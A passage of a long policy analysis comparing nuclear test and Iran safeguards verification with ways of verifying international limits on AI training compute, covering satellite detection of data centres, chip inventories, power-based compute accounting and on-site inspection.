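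Viktor Korshak, who heads the Russian Defence Ministry's monitoring service, insisted that the revocation had no bearing on this work, according to TASS's *Russia to boost its contribution into nuclear test monitoring* (2024). Korshak was not a neutral source, but Floyd, whose organisation receives the data, confirmed the main point. He said a year after the revocation that all 32 stations were providing data to the CTBTO and to other countries, as Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit* (2024) reported. In 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators in Dubna, near Moscow, and was renewing equipment at Peleduy and Bilibino, the two stations that had come back online in 2019.

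Russia had practical reasons to continue. Data from stations around the world help its specialists watch for American and Chinese tests. Cutting off its own stations would have aroused suspicion without hiding a large Russian test. Russia had also broken with the treaty only in part, since it remained a signatory and said it would keep observing the moratorium on testing. Its conduct is good evidence that an exchange of data can outlast the legal promise behind it, but Russia has not yet had to choose between sharing data and concealing a test.

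The stations also need regular upkeep, which a government could obstruct without announcing it. In 2025 the CTBTO carried out maintenance or gave technical support at more than 130 of them. It made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to fail, including one in Russia and one in China. Spare parts must clear the host country's customs, and delays there can keep a station out of service.

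### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests by decoupling them in underground cavities and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

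Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 about 720 kilometres away, at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion and said the data fitted neither an earthquake nor a mining blast, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

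The CTBTO (2026) issued a second statement that day, reporting that its network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the organisation could not determine their cause from the data. Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned them only 11 days after the first statement. The two statements are compatible, because the first denied that any event looked like a nuclear test and the second described events too weak to classify.

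The coordinates in the second statement give the American case little support. Osugi notes that both points are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are also about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion. But such weak signals give only rough locations, so the events could have been closer to the site and to each other than the coordinates suggest.

China called the accusation groundless. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno had referred to that announcement just before accusing China.

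### What outsiders could check

The recording came from PS23, a station of the international network, according to Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test*. China could not have switched the station off. Because the network shares its data, specialists in other countries did not have to rely on either government's account of what the station had recorded.

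NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found the signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern, but small earthquakes can show it too, especially when analysts have good data from only one station. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test, and Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that the evidence was not conclusive (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

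If the event was an explosion, its size depends on how it was set off. Osugi cites a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes, which assumes no cavity. According to a 2012 National Academy of Sciences study that Liang summarises, a cavity in hard rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The true yield would then be between

3 × 20 = 60 tonnes and 15 × 40 = 600 tonnes.

The yield of an explosion in salt, where the largest recorded reduction in signal is a factor of 70, could be as high as 1,050 tonnes. The same faint signal could therefore have come from a small earthquake, a modest chemical blast or a nuclear test of about a kiloton.

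Geology might narrow the range, but published accounts of it disagree. Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling. The geology also affects the chance of finding radioactive traces. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, warns that gases from a test in hard rock can seep out through cracks and reveal the test, whereas thick salt can seal them in. As of early 2026, nobody had announced detecting radioactive material from the alleged test. The lack of a reported detection is slight evidence against a test in rock and almost none against one in salt.

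Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They found no significant change, but consider this inconclusive because China could have used another part of the large site or left nothing visible from above. The images also would not show any vehicles or equipment that came and went between those dates.

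Kitov searched the network's data again with a more sensitive method, which compares each stretch of recording with the signals of past events from the same area. The software found 30 events around Lop Nur from 21 to 23 June, only one of which was in the CTBTO's routine bulletin. Analysts would still have to review these results. Twenty of the 30 events fell between 6:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, and Kitov suspects that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. The disputed signal arrived in the same part of the day, though this doesn't show that it was a mining blast. Analysts have to pick out a possible test from a background of small events that the bulletin mostly leaves out.

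### Below the threshold

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the network reliably identifies only those above about 500 tonnes. Smaller tests can still be useful to a weapons designer. The 2012 study found that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton with improving warhead designs. Analysts can identify explosions smaller than 500 tonnes at some places. Liang cites a 2020 report by two specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who thought that recordings of earlier tests at a known site might reveal new ones there of only a few tons. Testing in a dug cavity or at a different site removes much of that advantage.

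Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if Washington insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps up to 500 tons, and monitor them openly. That would bring the rule closer to what the instruments can detect. It would also legalise some tests the treaty was meant to stop, and a larger explosion set off in a cavity could still look like a permitted one.

Because the measurements cannot settle the matter, people's judgements have depended largely on how far they trust each government. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, told NPR that secret intelligence might support the American claim, which also fitted the busy construction at Lop Nur. Yeaw would not say whether such intelligence existed. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but argues that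 Germany should take a violation seriously, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing explanation. China may have little to offer, since any government would struggle to prove from documents alone that a faint tremor six years ago was natural.

Osugi writes that if the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an international inspection near the source of the signal. An inspection could have produced better evidence, but the inspectors would still have needed China to let them in.

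The two governments are no closer to agreeing on what happened. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests. In its announcement, the NNSA (2026) stated as fact that China had carried out such a test in June 2020. Nine days later, in a speech published by the Arms Control Association as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball said that the available data were still inconclusive and that nobody had independently confirmed the accusation.

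Kimball urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* that by October the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Visitors could place instruments much closer to the tunnels than the station in Kazakhstan is, but only while the host let them stay.

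## Watching data centres and chip supply from outside the country

AI training gives off no signal that travels as far as a seismic wave. The compressors and fans that cool the chips make the ground vibrate, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that a sensor must be near the building to detect this. Such a sensor could help confirm a suspicion about one site, perhaps an underground one, but could not be used to search a whole country. The operator could also damp the vibrations.

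Heat is the closest equivalent in AI training to the seismic waves from a bomb. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a state can't train a large model without releasing it, and the operator has to get it out of the building before the chips fail. Unlike seismic waves from an explosion, though, the heat has no distinctive pattern, so ten megawatts from a training run look the same as ten megawatts from a chatbot service. Outsiders therefore look for the buildings, cooling, electricity and chips that a large run requires.

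### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation surveys the world's AI data centres. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers can draw. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

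Analysts can badly misjudge a data centre's power use if they misidentify its cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An earlier count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite located only 15% of the chips. The survey concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and may miss many below 100 megawatts, so the uncounted capacity was not necessarily hidden. It also relies heavily on news reports, company statements and building permits to find sites. According to the Federation of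 American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

Images are better at checking what someone has already declared. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. FAS found that even the foundations were unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. A hostile state could keep aeroplanes out of its airspace, but it could not stop satellites from passing overhead.

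Once a site is finished, pictures show much less about it. Parked cars suggest that staff are present, and analysts can count the fans but can't tell how fast they are spinning. Infrared images might show whether the site is running. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, produces a heat island visible from space, though roofs and paving may account for some of the warmth. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take infrared images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. FAS leaves the question of how well such images would work for data centres to future research.

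### The smallest site that stands out

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They rely on Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence for a sharp limit, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

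A limit in that range makes physical sense because cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a cooling tower on a building that small looks odd because very few US commercial buildings of that size have one. At one megawatt, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

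Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, which matters as much to a verifier as the missed detections. If a country had 50,000 buildings of a plausible size and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 500 buildings without being able to send inspectors.

The site in the example, with 100,000 chips, is well above the threshold. Its chips are about as fast as H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, so by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb they draw about 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a slightly higher figure. It estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, or 1.19 kilowatts per chip. For the example, that means

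100,000 × 1.19 kilowatts = 119 megawatts.

Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40% at peak, which brings the total to about 143 to 167 megawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. A state would struggle to hide a project of that size from satellites.

But the rule limits the total number of operations, and a smaller site can reach the same total by running for longer.

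| Chips | Approximate power | Cooling visible from above | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | Large banks of cooling equipment | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like a hospital's | 8 years | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 8 years |

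A site that satellites can barely detect could therefore break the rule in under ten months. The actual times may be shorter, because Epoch AI believes developers train most leading models with 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on an H100. The site with 10,000 chips would then need about 145 days.

### Electricity and construction records

A data centre draws a high, steady load that shows up in a power company's records, but the records do not show what the power is for. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power, and officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Below one megawatt, a data centre looks like an ordinary commercial customer.

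The verifier also needs the power company's cooperation, which a hostile government would forbid. A state that planned ahead could generate its own electricity and leave no record with the grid, although the generators and their fuel supply might show up in satellite images.

Construction permits can be more informative. In the United States, Epoch AI finds the number and capacity of a site's backup generators in air-quality permits that local governments publish online. Other countries publish less, so China can learn more about American sites from public records than the United States can about Chinese ones. If relations broke down, either government could restrict access to new permits, but the other would keep its copies of the old ones.

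### Counting the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A verifier with access to these companies' records could estimate how many chips exist and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could currently run a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

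Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million such chips, of which analysts had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners held about 1.1 million and smaller or unknown owners held the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

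It is a very high detection threshold. A million chips like those in the example would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A cluster of 10,000 is only 0.05% of the world total, far less than the error in the count. The number also does not by itself indicate a violation, since a missing chip may be in a small company's server room or on a scrapheap. Export and customs records show where a seller shipped a chip, but a middleman can send it on to another country.

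The United States would gain more from these records than China would, because most of the companies are there or in places friendly to it. Everyone may know where China's chip factories are, but once inspectors leave, outsiders would have to infer the factories' output from imports of machines and materials. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

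### Intercepted traffic and secret sources

Intercepted communications reveal little about training, because the chips in a cluster exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outside traffic, such as downloads of training data, as modest and intermittent, and an operator can stop it by disconnecting the cluster from the internet.

Hackers or a human source could learn much more, including what the chips were doing. No one has published a detection threshold or false-alarm rate for such work, and Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear. A state may also be unwilling to share its evidence, which leaves outsiders guessing, as they were over Lop Nur. Agencies can keep working after relations break down, although the prover will then look harder for their sources.

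### A visible site can be training or serving users

Training a model and running it for customers require the same kind of building and often the same chips. Epoch AI notes that companies may use one data centre for experiments, training and deployment. It can also be unclear who uses a data centre. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though the site is in the United States and Google's ownership of the chips is public.

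Frequent infrared images might help show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, because customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run can go on around the clock. But an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work, and power meters inside the building would measure changes in activity much better.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, try to separate the two uses by having each company log its computing jobs, recording details such as the user, the model and the chip time. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing before a slowdown and 20% during one, but the data centres could look identical from above in both cases. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. However, auditors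 would need access to the companies' internal logs, and they would lose that access in a rupture.

### The promise of 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side was to use its own national technical means to verify compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. They also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification, although neither had to change its ordinary construction practices. The promise not to interfere protected only methods that complied with international law, so it covered a satellite in orbit but not a spy plane over Soviet territory.

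The two countries still argued about what counted as concealment. The Soviet Union complained about shelters over American missile silos. The United States said the shelters protected construction work from the weather.

An AI agreement could copy the 1972 promise not to interfere with satellites. The ban on concealment would be harder to adapt, because satellites can count missile silos but not chips inside a building. Every data centre has a roof, which the exception for ordinary construction would permit. A useful rule would have to be more specific, for example by requiring states to leave cooling equipment and substations uncovered and banning underground AI data centres. It would help most with large sites, since a one-megawatt site looks ordinary even without concealment. An agreement could hardly protect hacking or spying as ways of checking compliance, and the 1972 promise did not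 protect them either.

A prover could renounce these duties if relations broke down. But the satellites would stay in orbit, and buildings designed to be visible would be slow and expensive to replace.

### Smaller sites and smaller runs

A state could also hide a training run from satellites by spreading it over many sites. If it divided the 100,000 chips among 100 buildings, each would hold 1,000 chips and draw about one megawatt. The chips would have to exchange data over long-distance lines, which slows training, but even at half the efficiency the run would take only 58 days. The state would still have to acquire all 100,000 chips, so dividing them would not hide them from a count of chip sales. It would also move some of the training traffic onto lines that an intelligence agency might tap.

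Better algorithms are harder to counter because they reduce the number of chips needed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The rule in the example would not have required Anthropic to declare most of them.

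IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a domestic regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models, and that since June the company had recommended 10^25 for large developers. That may be a sensible limit for a regulator with access to company records. But a verifier outside the country would have to detect training that 1,000 chips could complete within ten months, in a building that looks like any other. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter agreement that would ban training above 10^24 operations, which the same chips could perform in 29 days.

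On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation, because unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, or might already be. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest could have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10^26. If Nesov is right, the example rule still applies to the strongest models but may not after the next round of improvements.

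*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers limits based on pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss tracks a model's abilities more directly than a count of operations does, but it misses whatever the model learns later. Nobody can measure it from a satellite image or a chip count, so the verifier would depend even more on the prover's cooperation.

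### How far outside evidence can go

Those who put more trust in outside evidence argue that it only has to expose large violations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* stresses that the chillers of a large site are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, and they expect independent detection methods to work better together. If satellites, sales records and intelligence each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, and failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that states that tracked every new chip from the factory would have to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start of the agreement.

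This is a good reason to doubt that a state could hide a large site built from scratch. A government can switch off a meter on its own soil, but it does not control foreign satellites or a foreign company's sales records. The three methods may fail together, however, because a state determined to hide a site would use smuggled chips, its own generators and a small, loyal staff all at once. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even a complete inventory goes out of date if the prover moves chips out of known buildings after the inspectors leave.

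The argument is much weaker for data centres that everyone knows about. A site the size of Google's in Omaha, running at the same 40% of its theoretical speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A state that had expelled its inspectors could run the forbidden job there without buying chips or building anything. Satellite images and sales records would show nothing new, and the verifier would need a source inside to find out.

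## On-site inspection and the equipment inspectors leave behind

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and measure how heavily they are being used, neither of which is possible from satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech scheme in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chip leaves. According to the *Summary* of the paper by MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart both work, states could start almost immediately with current technology.

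### A first visit and a return visit

Nuclear inspections start with an itemised inventory, which plant operators give to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare the inventory with their own measurements. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) adapts this to data centres, whose operators would confidentially list their chips, other processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

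At the example site with 100,000 chips, inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a sample from the list cannot reveal chips that the prover left off it. To find those, inspectors have to walk through the whole building, compare it with the floor plans and look for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors search for hidden power cables and backup generators without meters, and check that the cooling equipment matches the measured power.

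Before leaving, the inspectors install equipment to detect changes while they are away. Seals on the server cabinets show whether anyone has opened them, cameras record people carrying hardware in or out, and meters record how much electricity each group of servers uses. If this record has no breaks, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge, and on the next visit they can check the seals and the footage instead of recounting everything.

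Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices on site while the owner watches, as IAEA inspectors do. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they collect nothing else. This limits the risk of spying, but the verifier gets new readings only when its inspectors visit.

### Compute accounting

Inspectors also need to know what the chips did between visits. In compute accounting, they estimate how much computing a site performed and compare it with the work the prover declared. A large surplus may indicate an undeclared run.

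Power meters can supply the estimate. Baker and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt,

where P(t) is the power that the chips draw at time t and E(t) is the number of operations they get from each joule of energy. If both stay constant, this is simply the energy used multiplied by the operations per joule. At the example site, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1,190 watts and perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.4 × 10^11 operations per joule. In 29 days the site uses about 3 × 10^14 joules, so it performs

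3 × 10^14 × 3.4 × 10^11 ≈ 10^26 operations.

If accurate meters had recorded only a tenth of that energy, the site could not have finished the run.

The estimate is much less useful when the discrepancy is small, because outsiders don't know exactly how efficiently the chips worked. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. Suppose inspectors expect 40% at the example site, but the prover's engineers have secretly reached 50%. In 30 days the site performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the prover declares only the 1.04 × 10^26 that the inspectors expect. At that rate, the hidden fifth adds up to an undeclared run of 10^26 operations in just under four months.

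The inspectors could assume 50% efficiency from the start, but an honest site that managed only 40% would then have a fifth of its chip time unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, although that would mean giving technology to a rival. They also suggest checking whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared work. A sudden gain in efficiency might change that pattern, but researchers don't yet know how easily a prover could fake it.

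Repeated calculations cause another error. During training, developers often have chips recalculate a result because fetching a stored copy would take longer. Recalculation also uses electricity, so a prover could claim that electricity used for hidden work went to recalculation. Baker and colleagues would cap the amount of recalculation, which would make training somewhat less efficient.

The energy needed for each operation also depends on the temperature, the clock speed and the type of arithmetic. The effect of temperature can be small, as when Meta trained Llama 3 and the speed varied by only 1–2% with the time of day. The position of the meters may matter more. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but inspectors must then subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately avoids this problem but may require modified servers. Neither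 method works if the prover has run a power cable that bypasses the meters.

### A draft treaty with permanent inspection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes continuous on-site checks. The draft agreement covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to move such clusters into declared facilities and register every chip, with its serial number if it has one. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a state could not write off chips and secretly keep them.

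Inspectors, cameras and sensors would then monitor how each site used its chips. If the treaty's technical body decided that these methods could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring.

The draft also allows limits on the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data needed for many groups to train a model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

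If the agreement broke down, the prover could switch the chips back on and install faster cables. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a state that kept its chips might break out of the agreement too quickly for others to react. If states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They would still let states keep the chips for their benefits, and rely on other states to enforce the agreement, if necessary by disabling data centres.

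### How earlier inspectors got access

Rival states have accepted permanent inspectors before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the factory.

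This worked because a missile is large and has to leave through the gate. At a data centre, guards at the gate could intercept deliveries of chips, but they could not tell what the chips were doing. Someone could also send a finished model out over a cable. AI inspectors would therefore need to go further into the building than the inspectors at Votkinsk did.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Agreements among many states more often used an international institution. Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival did. The IAEA alone uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a state finds it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as political.

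### Which equipment still works

Much of the equipment could keep recording after the inspectors had left, provided that the prover did not touch it.

| Equipment | After the inspectors leave | What inspectors could learn if they returned |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on a cabinet | Needs no power | Whether someone opened the cabinet, but not what they did |
| Camera with a battery | Can record for months | Who moved hardware within its view |
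| Power meter | Records while it stays connected | How much electricity passed through it, but not through a hidden cable |
| Live data link | Stops when the prover cuts it | When it stopped |

IranWire reports that some of the IAEA's portable cameras can run on batteries for months, and that metal seals protect the cameras' memory. Each seal has a serial number on the outside and unique markings on the inside. Inspectors record the markings in advance, and tampering with the seal changes them. Inspectors must collect the seals and send them to the agency's headquarters for analysis before they can trust the recordings.

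### Cameras and seals in Iran

The IAEA tried to preserve continuity of knowledge in this way in Iran. Under a 2015 nuclear deal, its inspectors monitored Iran's uranium and its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped implementing it altogether in February 2021. Iran and the IAEA then agreed that the agency's cameras would keep running but that the recordings would stay in Iran. According to the United States Institute of Peace, Iran promised to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, and threatened to delete them otherwise.

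Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, compared the system to an aircraft's black box. According to Kayhan Life's *IAEA Chief Grossi Describes Black Box-Type Deal Reached with Iran*, he expected to learn later exactly how many components Iran had made. Iran did not carry out its threat in May, and the recordings remained under seal.

The equipment needed servicing at least every three months, and inspectors missed that deadline in August 2021 because Iran had not answered their requests, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. Grossi told the agency's board that his confidence in the record had fallen significantly, according to Crisis Group. The record already had a gap at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, where Iran removed four cameras after a reported attack in June 2021 and some of the data was lost. The IAEA could not install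 replacements until December and could not be certain that Iran had made no parts in between.

In June 2022 Iran demanded that the IAEA remove all the equipment it had installed under the deal, including 27 cameras. Inspectors stored it in Iran under seal. In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Grossi judged that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but it lasted far longer. In the IAEA's September report under the same title (2022), Grossi explained that to rebuild the record, Iran would have to hand over its production records, and inspectors would have to carry out extra checks and establish whether the sealed recordings were complete. Even if this succeeded, they would have considerable difficulty confirming the number of centrifuges. The IAEA's *Verification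 and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the agency had concluded that it could not restore this knowledge.

Inspectors could still track Iran's uranium by visiting its enrichment plants until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked the country's nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, on the day the attacks began. Satellite images showed which buildings the bombs had damaged, but not what had happened to the uranium.

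Grossi told the board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had spared (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025 and could not verify the stock of enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) names the Bushehr power plant as the only facility inspected "since last June", which is consistent with Grossi's statement only if "last June" means June 2026.

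Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the US president was threatening further attacks. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The agency knows even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If inspectors regain access to the enriched uranium, they can compare it with the estimate of 440.9 kilograms, but they have no earlier inspection of the Isfahan plant to use as a baseline.

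Rebuilding the record of an AI site would be harder in one respect than rebuilding that of a nuclear site. Inspectors could restore the inventory by recounting the chips, just as they can weigh the remaining uranium, but they cannot tell from a recovered chip what it computed last year. To learn how the prover had used the chips, they would need surviving meter readings or logs, or would have to rely on the prover's own records.

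### How quickly a baseline ages

The last full inspection gives the verifier a reliable baseline count of the chips on a known date. Suppose the inspectors leave on 1 March and the state then adds 20,000 unmonitored chips a month, from smugglers or its own factories. After five months, 100,000 chips are unaccounted for. They can perform 10^26 operations in about 29 more days, so the state could finish an undeclared run by the end of August.

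The state could finish sooner by starting the run with the first chips and adding the others as they arrived. One chip performs about 1.04 × 10^21 operations in a 30-day month, so the run requires about 96,000 chip-months, each equal to one chip working for a month. If the chips arrive at a steady rate, they complete 10,000 × t² chip-months of work in t months. The total reaches 96,000 after about 3.1 months, in early June. Outsiders who count chip sales could easily miss additions of this size.

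The same calculation gives how soon states with different stocks of chips could finish the run, assuming they use every chip for it and add new ones at a steady rate.

| Known chips when inspectors leave | Unmonitored chips added each month | Earliest finish of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 27 days |
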